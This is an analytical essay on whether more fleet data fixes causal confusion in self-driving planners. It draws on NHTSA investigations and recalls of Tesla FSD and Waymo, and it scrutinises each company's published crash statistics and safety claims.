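Waymo argues against pure end-to-end systems because nobody can easily see how they reach decisions, so developers need an independent way to stop bad ones. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. Both points concern how harmful the errors that remain after scaling can be. They are not evidence that scaling leaves more errors in an end-to-end system than in Waymo's own. Waymo says it tried such systems but publishes no results. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with its long head start.

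### How far these methods depend on a fleet

Supporters of fleet data reasonably reply that these methods need fleet recordings. Bansal and colleagues made their altered paths from real drives. Lu and colleagues had to search 4 million segments to find 400,000 hard ones, and even with rewards in the training, increasing the hard segments from 40,000 to 400,000 cut failures from 3.61% to 2.59%. A company with more recordings can find more near misses and generate many variations of each for its planner to practise on. Tesla's simulator learns from the fleet's clips, and GAIA-3's realism presumably comes partly from its tenfold increase in data. On this view, the fleet is now useful mainly as a source of practice material rather than examples to copy.

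That is probably right about rare events and how the road looks, but the data don't all have to come from a company's own cars. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo uses it to simulate tornadoes, floods and an encounter with an elephant, most of which its cars have never recorded.

A planner may not need fleet data to learn what to do, as opposed to what the road looks like. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, trained planners entirely by having simulated cars drive among one another on CARLA's maps. The planners had no recordings of human drivers to copy, so they can't have learned from recordings that a stopped car stays stopped. They come close to the best results on standard planning benchmarks that they did not train on. But they plan from a list of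 where everything is, which a car on the road has to work out from its sensors, so these results don't show whether a camera-based planner could do without fleet data.

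## Failures of these systems on public roads

If Tesla's and Waymo's planners still rely on the wrong cues, some of the resulting mistakes should show up on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls in the United States, has files describing many driving mistakes by these systems. Its investigators look for danger and broken traffic laws, not for the cue a network relied on, so readers have to infer causal confusion from other details.

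### Red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into Tesla cars that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency started from 58 reports. Of these, 44 were complaints from the public, and the others were news stories and the crash reports that carmakers must file when driver assistance was engaged shortly before an impact. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

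The table shows how NHTSA sorted them. Some reports describe more than one kind of violation, so the rows overlap.

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction on red, or misreading the light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering the opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

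In all six red-light crash reports, the Tesla ran the light and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

NHTSA is mainly concerned with whether such manoeuvres happen too suddenly for a supervising driver to prevent them. A driver whose car has stopped properly at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off again while the light is still red.

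The wrong-way reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. A network that has learned when to use an empty oncoming lane, as Elluswamy wants, may also use one at the wrong time. But a car that misread lane markings would look the same from outside, and NHTSA's summary does not describe what lay ahead of each car.

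By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a list of questions, the total had reached 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 news stories. The agency also included violations at railway crossings in the alleged defect. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) describes a Tesla using FSD that drove onto railway tracks in Pennsylvania in June 2025. A freight train hit it a few minutes after the occupants had got out.

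Later versions have not removed the problem entirely. In August 2026 a driver said that FSD version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). One driver's report can't show whether such failures have become rarer.

Tesla asked several times for more time to answer NHTSA's questions. In January it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, most of them unrelated to traffic violations (NHTSA, 2026). In March NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to hand over its tests and software changes (NHTSA, 2026). *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2026) set a 17 April deadline for Tesla's accounts of individual crashes. By early September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation and had not led to a recall, according to Sina.

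### Poor visibility and school zones

In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The wider inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA was examining six more incidents that might be related, according to Electrek.

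Of the crashes in Tesla's federal record, those in poor visibility have the clearest cause. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a separate function is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers disclosed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that a later update to the warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes.

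A network that never detected the car ahead had no real reason to brake, so these are perception errors. Causal confusion may still have made them worse. Human drivers usually slow down when they can't see, but a planner that depends heavily on its own speed might carry on as before. VAD did almost exactly that when researchers tested it with blank camera images. To find out whether FSD did too, investigators would need its planned path in the seconds before each crash. NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla in July for drawings of that path, along with video and vehicle logs.

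The petition about Tesla's robotaxis alleges a different kind of error, speeding in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on it on 9 October 2026 and estimates that it concerns about 1,000 driverless cars (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has four incidents and no crashes on file. It has not yet decided whether to investigate, and *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline for deciding at around 21 January 2027.

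If the claim is right, the car may have missed the sign or misjudged whether the lower limit was in force. It may also have copied human drivers, many of whom exceed the limit in school zones. In that case, more clips of ordinary drivers would not remove the habit, just as they would not remove rolling through stop signs.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo's failures are harder to trace to a planner trained to imitate human driving, because the fault may also lie in the separate perception system or the check on planned paths. The cars also drive with nobody at the wheel, so there is no driver to step in and correct a mistake, as a Tesla driver might.

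The longest-running problem is cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car doing this. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation of about 2,000 vehicles on 17 October. According to The Robot Report, the agency said the car had failed to remain stopped for a bus with flashing lights and its stop arm out. The Austin school district reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, according to KSAT (2025).

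Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo limited the recall to versions released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, and reported no collisions. The starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, a driving system can lose an ability from one release to the next even as its developer collects more driving data.

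Incidents continued after the fix. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

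The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was on the road for 89 days before the fix was complete, and another 354 days passed before NHTSA opened its query. At a constant daily rate, about 80% of the incidents would fall after the fix. If the true share were 55%, the daily rate would have dropped by roughly 70%. These estimates don't account for school holidays or changes in fleet size. The figures do show that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company had identified the fault and corrected for it.

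Road closures show a similar pattern. Waymo issued a recall in spring 2026 after an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). In July it issued another because its cars could drive at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Some cars drove past ramp-closure signs to enter these zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

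In November, Waymo announced two more recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

Most of these failures seem to come from gaps in training data rather than reliance on false cues. Floods, closed ramps and officers directing traffic are rare in recordings of ordinary driving, so a planner trained on those recordings may handle them badly. The school bus failures are harder to classify. Drivers often pass vehicles stopped at the kerb, and a stopped bus with its arm out differs from these only in a few small features. A planner that had learned "stop, check, then go round" from delivery vans could apply it to buses, which would be a kind of causal confusion. But the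 same behaviour could result from a perception system missing the stop arm or a mistake in a rule for buses. Waymo left the cause field blank on its recall forms for the school bus, flood and construction-zone failures, so the forms don't help to choose between these explanations.

None of the investigations or recalls described here involves Wayve's software. This is not evidence that cars running it avoid such mistakes, because the records cover only American roads, and how often a company appears in them depends on how many cars it has there.

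### Why a stopped car might set off on red

The best candidates for causal confusion in the federal files are the crashes in which a Tesla came to a full stop, then moved off although the light had not changed. These are more puzzling than crashes in which the car drove straight through, because the car had evidently responded to something at the junction. Sina reports that investigators therefore attributed the fault to FSD's decisions and not its perception. NHTSA's opening document doesn't contain that conclusion, and in some of the complaints it counts, the car reportedly displayed the wrong signal. Stopping first also doesn't rule out a perception error, because a network can read a light correctly and then misread it.

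At least six explanations fit such a crash.

The simplest explanation is that the driver caused the failure. A person who presses the accelerator by mistake or from impatience can move the car while FSD is still engaged. NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash that had drawn attention to the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

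The car may have misread its own traffic light. One misread frame should not make a real car move, but low sun, a dark lens or a flickering lamp could cause it to misread many frames in a row.

The car may have read a signal meant for another lane. Many junctions have separate signals for turning traffic, mounted a few metres from those for traffic going straight. A car that matches the wrong signal to its lane will see a clear green light and set off. The repeated incidents at Joppa fit this explanation well, because a confusing signal layout would cause errors at the same place, while chance misreadings would be scattered across the country. A fix for one junction also fits, though NHTSA does not describe what Tesla changed there.

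A neighbouring car may have triggered the failure. When a light turns green, the cars in the next lane usually pull away at about the same moment, so their movement predicts the driver's next action very well. But the cue is spurious, and it misleads the system whenever the turning lane gets its green first. Relying on it would be causal confusion in the strict sense, and could also cause repeated failures at one junction if the turning lane there always went first.

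The network may have learned to go after a stop and a short wait, rather than to wait for a green light. American drivers are usually allowed to turn right on red after a full stop, and they also stop and then go at stop signs. Their recordings therefore contain many cases in which a car stops, waits a few seconds for a gap and moves off without a green light. A network that learned to go whenever it had stopped and the way was clear would cross on red the same way. Holtz and colleagues' planner did much the same at a simulated pedestrian crossing.

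Finally, the developers may have made the car too ready to move. Adding clips of drivers pulling away, or favouring plans that make progress, can reduce inertia but also make the car pull away at red lights.

Of these explanations, only reliance on the neighbouring car and reliance on the learned sequence are clearly causal confusion. The explanations can also combine. For example, a planner that is too ready to act will respond to a weaker cue from the neighbouring car.

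### How logs and replays could separate the explanations

In its December letter, NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation. The timeline was to include how FSD classified each signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, what FSD planned to do next, when the car stopped and moved off, and what the driver did with the pedals and wheel.

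Such a log would settle some cases. If it showed that the driver pressed the accelerator just before the car moved, that would point to the driver. If it changed from red to green while the video still showed red, that would point to a perception error. If it showed red throughout and the car set off anyway, the remaining possible causes would be the neighbouring car, the learned sequence and the tuning.

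But the log of an end-to-end network can be misleading, because the car's acceleration may not depend on the signal state that the network reports. To establish a cause, engineers have to replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software with one thing changed and see whether the car still starts moving. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's simulator can already alter a recorded scene in this way.

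| Explanation | What the log should show | Change in the replay that should keep the car stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The driver pressed the accelerator | A pedal input just before the car moves | Removing the pedal input |
| It misread its own light | Its own light changes to green in the log, but not on video | Making the red lamp clearer |
| It read another lane's light | A green that matches a neighbouring signal | Turning only that signal red |
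| It followed a neighbouring car | Red throughout; the car moves just after its neighbour | Keeping the neighbour still |
| It learned "stop, then go" | Red throughout; the car moves once the junction clears | Putting traffic or pedestrians back |
| Tuning against hesitation | Red or an uncertain reading; no single trigger | Running a less eager version on the same scene |

As in the stuck-car test, the edits would have to cover the recorded history as well as the last frame. The replay can end as soon as the car decides to go or stay, so the test doesn't require generating what happens next.

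Replaying one crash would still be weak evidence, because removing the neighbouring car might stop the departure only by making the scene unlike the network's training data. If the same edit kept the car still in most of the recordings from Joppa, and an irrelevant edit such as removing a parked car did not, that would be strong evidence of causal confusion at that junction. Engineers could then run the recordings through older and newer versions of FSD, or through copies trained on fewer clips, to see whether the neighbour's influence shrinks as the data grows.

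The answer affects how much more fleet data would help. More clips should help a network that misreads lights or matches them to the wrong lane. They should also help a network that moves off because the car beside it does, since any fleet records many drivers who wait while the turning lane moves. This is the favourable case, in which the cue often appears without the cause. More clips of the same mix would do little to correct a car that its developers had set to proceed too readily.

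Outsiders can't run these tests, and the crash records that NHTSA publishes often lack basic facts. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched one New Jersey crash to the federal data. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic, killing its 82-year-old driver. Tesla reported that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged" and that it held the car's recorded data, but it redacted three of the report's fields. The public record doesn't show whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance. In November 2026, The Driven's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) also left it unclear which system was on.

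The New Jersey crash fits causal confusion quite well, but a failure to detect the stop sign would also explain it. Bansal and colleagues warned that a planner trained to imitate human drivers can learn to stop only if it is already slowing down, and such a planner would drive past a stop sign at speed. A replay could distinguish the two explanations by changing the car's recorded motion so that it appeared to be braking gently. If the network then stopped at the sign, the missing cue was its own slowing. If it still drove on, a perception failure would be the more likely cause.

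Even Tesla may not have the data for every case. Under the March memo, Tesla was to send a written account of any incident for which the agreed data doesn't exist. In the low-visibility inquiry, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

No failure in these public records can be attributed to causal confusion. The poor-visibility crashes have the clearest explanation, which is a problem with perception. Causal confusion is one of several plausible explanations for the cars that set off on red, and the repeated failures at Joppa make confusion between signals slightly more likely.

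### Inertia in the public record

Inertia makes a car wait too long, but the failures in these files mostly involve cars moving when they should have waited. Teslas set off on red, and Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for school buses and police officers. The way the reports come in can explain this pattern by itself, so the pattern doesn't show that developers have fixed the problem of cars getting stuck and now face the opposite one.

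NHTSA defines the alleged defect in terms of red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings. Sitting through a green light falls outside this definition, so the driver has nothing to report to a safety agency. The counts in this investigation could therefore be the same whether this inertia had fallen by 90% since version 12 or doubled.

Complaints can't show how often FSD commits even the violations they cover, such as running a red light. There were 80 reports among 2.88 million vehicles, or one for every 36,000, but many owners don't use FSD, and most who catch a mistake in time presumably don't report it to the government. Publicity also affects how many people complain. Between October and December 2025, the number of crash reports in the investigation rose from 11 to 14, while complaints rose from 44 to 62. News of the investigation may have prompted an unknown number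 of those 18 new complaints.

The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the system. Tesla had 1.48 million paying FSD users in mid-2026, 56% more than a year earlier, according to Sina. If the complaint rate per user stayed the same, complaints would rise by 56% with no change in the software. The reports also mix software versions, since the investigation covers those Tesla called "Beta", some of which predate the single network. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version in each incident and for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged. With both, it could calculate violations per mile for each version, though only for reported violations.

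Tesla could use its cars' logs to measure inertia. It could look at every time FSD was waiting at a red light that turned green, and count how often the driver pressed the accelerator before the car moved. If that happened at one light in 1,000, a million lights would yield about 1,000 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. FSD has more than a million users, so collecting that much data would take a few days at most. Drivers also press the pedal out of impatience, so the count should be interpreted alongside how long people take to set off at the same lights when they drive themselves. Waymo could directly measure how long its cars take to move after a light turns green, because nobody in them can step in.

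A fall in the rate of stuck cars would still have to be compared with the rate of departures on red, because a car that is quicker to set off also gets stuck less. If stuck cars became rarer while red-light violations per mile held steady or fell, the network would have become better at telling when to go from when to wait. The developers would only have moved the threshold for setting off if one rate fell as the other rose.

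## How far the companies' evidence can be trusted

Tesla and Waymo have the logs to make these counts, but neither has published them. Outsiders have to judge the companies' claims from what the companies choose to release or must release by law. The table ranks that material roughly from hardest to easiest to check.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What an outsider can check | What it can show about spurious cues |
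|---|---|---|---|
| Executive statements | Musk on how many clips a network needs | Predictions, once the date has passed | Almost nothing |
| Release notes | The 25-fold gain claimed for FSD version 15 | Whether a feature exists | Almost nothing |
| Demonstration drives | Wayve's press rides in Tokyo | What the car did on that route | That a car can get something right, not how often |
| Company safety reports | Tesla's report on FSD | Definitions and arithmetic | Nothing directly |
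| Technical reports on private data | Waymo's scaling study | The method, and whether the conclusions follow | A good deal, if the researchers run the right test |
| Peer-reviewed crash studies | Waymo's comparison with human drivers | The method, the benchmark and many of the crashes | Nothing directly |
| Regulators' records | NHTSA's crash filings | Single events, unless the company redacts them | Hints about causes |

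Crash studies and regulators' records are the easiest evidence to check, but a crash seldom reveals which cue a network used. Roelofs and colleagues tested this directly by deleting irrelevant road users from recorded scenes. Only the companies can repeat such a test on their current models, and they could publish the results in a technical report.

Some of Musk's statements can be tested. He once indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough for safe unsupervised operation. Electrek reports that he raised the figure to about 10 billion in January 2026, after Tesla had missed its target for the end of 2025. The fleet has since passed 10 billion miles, and FSD still needs a supervising driver. This is a reason to give little weight to his other round numbers, including the ten million clips, though it doesn't show that more miles have stopped helping.

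Demonstration drives are weak evidence when the network has trained on the route. Such a network can drive partly from familiar landmarks, so a spurious cue is least likely to fail there. Two of the nine former Tesla data labellers Reuters (2026) interviewed said that before Tesla demonstrated its Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the prototypes along the route every night for weeks, from 6 p.m. until dawn. Labellers then spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and lane lines on the video.

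### How Tesla counts miles and crashes

Tesla's cars report crashes automatically. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, then divides the miles driven with FSD by the number of major collisions. In 2026, FSD had one major collision per 5.3 million miles, about one-eighth the rate for the average American driver, who had one per 660,000 miles.

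Much of that ratio comes from the choice of comparison group. Teslas that people drive manually, with automatic emergency braking and similar features, have one major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Compared with those cars, the ratio is 2.4.

The mix of roads accounts for some of the rest. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies compiled to win an exemption from European rules, breaks down the company's North American figures for January to October 2025.

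| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Manual, with active safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

People use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rare. A fairer comparison takes FSD's crash rate on each kind of road and weights it by the manual drivers' share of miles there:

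$$0.46 \times 0.118 + 0.10 \times 0.144 + 0.33 \times 0.383 + 0.11 \times 0.597 \approx 0.26$$

This adjustment lowers the ratio of the manual rate to FSD's rate from about 2.5 (0.51 versus 0.20) to about 1.9. That would still be a large safety gain if it held up against the other objections.

### Objections to the report and Tesla's replies

For its own cars, Tesla's headline comparison counts only crashes severe enough to fire an airbag. Its figure for the "average American driver" comes from a federal sample of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and many of those were too mild to fire an airbag. In an analysis for Reuters, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's earlier claim of a tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Part of the remaining advantage comes from newer safety equipment, since the average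 Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8.

Tesla defends the tow-away sample as the closest match in severity among the federal sources it considered. It also correctly points out that many crashes are never reported to police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, but crashes that need a tow truck probably go unreported less often than minor ones. Tesla's better argument is that the comparison within its own fleet uses the same sensors throughout, and that the national average is only supporting evidence. But the eightfold figure comes from the comparison with the national average, which is the one Tesla's executives have advertised.

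In November 2025 Tesla published its definitions and dropped miles driven on Autopilot, which had made the earlier figures look better because drivers use it mostly on highways. It kept the tow-away comparison and the five-second window. NHTSA uses a 30-second window, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a driver surprised by a dangerous manoeuvre can need longer than five seconds to react. Koopman (2025) also notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications may never reach Tesla's database.

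Koopman concludes that we can learn nothing useful about FSD's safety from the report, and that FSD could be more or less dangerous than manual driving. This seems too severe now that Tesla has published figures by road type. His own estimate of the highway advantage, 1.8 times, matches the figure Tesla later gave European regulators. But he is right about selection, because drivers choose when to use FSD and may turn it off in glare, heavy traffic or roadworks. Tesla concedes in *Article 39* that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its comparisons should be read "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

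Human supervision matters more than any of these for the question of spurious cues. If FSD sets off on a red light and the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the crash rate doesn't include the mistake. In *Article 39*, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. The crash rate therefore measures the car and the driver together, and an attentive driver can hide many of the network's mistakes.

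### Does Tesla's record improve as its fleet drives more?

*Article 39* also has the closest public equivalent to a curve showing how crash rates change as a fleet grows. From 2024 to 2025, miles driven with FSD on newer cars grew about 4.5-fold. The FSD rate of major collisions on urban collector roads fell from 0.67 to 0.38 per million miles, while the rate for manual driving there barely changed. The FSD rates on arterial and local roads fell by similar proportions, though on fewer crashes. The highway rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance.

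This favours the companies' case, but version 13 of FSD reached customers between the two periods and changed more than the amount of data. Miles driven with FSD are also not the same as clips in the training set. The trend within 2025 is uneven. On local roads, 15 of the year's 49 major collisions happened in October, which put that month's rate slightly above the rate for manual driving. One month on one type of road could easily be chance.

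Tesla tracks a more informative measure, the number of miles between driver interventions. Reuters reports that screens in Tesla's Utah labelling office showed this figure. A former employee said it went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. This is one person's recollection, and people who spend their days watching clips of failures may remember the bad weeks best. But the report does show that Tesla has these figures over time.

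### Redacted crash filings

American crash filings ought to provide a check on company figures. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies must report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough. For driver assistance such as FSD, the crash must involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless cars, companies must also report tow-aways and most crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage.

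NHTSA's crash-reporting scheme doesn't cover near misses, so Tesla files nothing when one of its cars runs a red light and hits nobody. NHTSA describes the scheme as an early-warning tool for finding defects. It doesn't collect the miles each company drives, so the filings can't yield a crash rate. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, but the number of users is growing too.

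Tesla also keeps much of what it files with regulators from the public. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal told NHTSA in a letter that no other reporting company routinely redacts its crash details (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked why the agency, which can review confidentiality claims, lets Tesla's stand. When NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about whether the Cybercab meets federal standards, the public version of the answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

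*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. Each car may have stopped for something that wasn't there and then stayed put through inertia, which would be a symptom of causal confusion. It may also have stopped by design, because FSD slows to a halt when a driver ignores its warnings for too long. The redacted text might have shown whether a fault or a safety feature stopped the cars.

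### Counts made by outsiders

Outside counts are also biased, and not always in Tesla's favor. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. By Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, human drivers would have had about four. This comparison is biased against Tesla because the filings for driverless cars include fairly light damage, while Tesla's benchmark counts collisions in which the car's sensors came close to firing the airbags.

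Some owners log their drives and interventions on volunteer websites. These logs avoid the company's selection of data but introduce the owners' own. People who log every drive are probably keener on the technology than most, and may choose difficult roads to test it or avoid places where they know it fails. Each owner also decides what counts as critical. When the car fails to move at a green light, the driver can nudge the accelerator without switching FSD off, so a site that counts disengagements can miss inertia altogether.

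These samples are also small. Suppose volunteers log 10,000 miles on a new version and record five critical interventions. That is one per 2,000 miles, but with so few events, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 860 to 6,200 miles. If version 15 averages 50,000 miles between critical interventions, as Electrek estimated, volunteers would need to log half a million miles to see about ten, and a new version often arrives before then.

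### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's crash record is much better evidence about safety. Its latest analysis covers 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of June 2026. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars were in about 185 and that human drivers would have been in about 1,026.

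Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates. It adjusts for the kinds of roads and neighbourhoods its cars use, and compares crashes of the same type, such as those in which an airbag deployed. The cars have no driver, so the results can't be credited to a human at the wheel. The serious-injury figure rests on few events, though. In the analysis to March 2026, Waymo's dashboard showed 47 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, a 94% reduction, which implies that about three occurred.

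A paper led by Waymo's own researchers and accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers 56.7 million miles. It reports that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Outsiders can repeat much of this analysis because federal filings list the crashes, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. That study is a partly independent check, because insurance claims come from people outside the company, but Waymo's staff worked on it too.

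### Why a safe car can have a confused planner

Waymo's crash rate measures the whole system, of which the planner is only one part. Lidar and radar detect objects that a camera may miss, detailed maps supply information when visibility is poor, and the validation layer can block a dangerous plan. If the planner relied on a spurious cue, any of these might prevent a crash.

As an invented example, suppose Waymo's cars met one red light per mile, or 270 million in all, and the planner wrongly planned to go at one in 100,000 of them because a neighbouring car had set off. That would be 2,700 serious errors. If the validation layer caught 99% of them, the cars would act on the other 27, and if one in ten of those injured someone, about three of the 185 injury crashes would have this cause. Removing the fault entirely would therefore hardly change the headline reduction.

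Inertia would show up even less in the injury record, because a stationary car at a green light rarely injures anybody and Waymo's remote staff can guide a car that can't determine how to proceed. Waymo could therefore have a serious inertia problem and still have an excellent injury record. The record does rule out a planner so confused that its mistakes regularly get past the other safeguards.

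The trend in crash reductions also doesn't show what additional training data contributes. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles, and later reported the same reduction over 270 million. Both percentages are calculated over all of the company's earlier driving as well, so they change slowly as the system improves. The mileage also measures miles driven, not the size of the training set.

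### What each company gains from its argument

Tesla sells cars that rely on cameras, and its promise of autonomy depends on learning from its fleet. European approval of FSD matters to its car sales, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) describes Tesla's campaign to pressure the EU into granting it. Wayve needs carmakers to believe that a learned driving model can work in new cars and new countries without years of local engineering. Both companies benefit if investors and customers think that more data will reduce the remaining errors.

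Waymo gains from the opposite view. It argues that driving safely takes several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, a separate check on the planner and long driverless experience, all of which it already has. Tesla's strategy is roughly to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone, and Waymo calls that approach "a false summit" in its list of ten lessons. Waymo would make this argument whether or not the evidence was good, though that doesn't make it wrong.

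A company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interests. Elluswamy weakens the simplest sales pitch of his employer, Tesla, when he says that a network trained only on recordings can have excellent open-loop scores and still drive badly. Kendall's doubt that more data alone will remove errors deserves somewhat less weight, because Wayve markets itself on learning efficiently from less data. Waymo's finding that planners improve steadily with scale fits poorly with its case against relying on AI alone, so the finding is more credible than it would be from Tesla. But Waymo also has plenty of data and computing power, so it can profit from scale too.

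Tesla also describes its evidence differently to different audiences. On its website, it calls the safety gain from FSD "clear and undeniable", but it tells European regulators that the underlying comparisons are associations that may reflect when drivers choose to use the system. It has not always been this careful with regulators. According to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials slides with the sevenfold claim and an estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. That estimate assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in America, including lorries and motorcycles.

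### The case for keeping the data private

The companies have reasons not to publish recordings. Driving clips show faces, number plates and people's homes, and vehicle logs reveal where a customer went and when. A company's rules for choosing clips are also valuable, because a rival that learned which events trigger a recording could copy years of work.

The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, which approved FSD in April 2026, told Reuters that explaining how it had judged the system safe would expose Tesla's trade secrets. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that Tesla had been pressing RDW for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW says it ran its own extensive tests on tracks and public roads, but it has not said how it measured safety in them. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told the reporters that RDW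 is withholding far too much information.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold clips but a weak one to withhold counts. Competition is a stronger reason to withhold counts, because rivals could use a table showing how failures fall with data to judge how much data is worth collecting. Still, Waymo, Li Auto and NVIDIA have all published scaling curves for research models. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council suggested, as a compromise, giving the data to a university and letting a qualified researcher verify the claims. Outside examiners would also keep companies from learning the test scenes in advance and training on them.

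### The least a company could publish

A company could test whether fleet data cures causal confusion by training copies of one model on 1%, 10% and all of its present training set, then running the stuck-car test and similar tests for other cues on each copy. It would draw the smaller sets at random from the full set to keep the mix of clips the same. A fourth copy, trained on as much data as the 10% copy but with clips drawn at random from the fleet's everyday driving, would show how much the selection of clips contributes.

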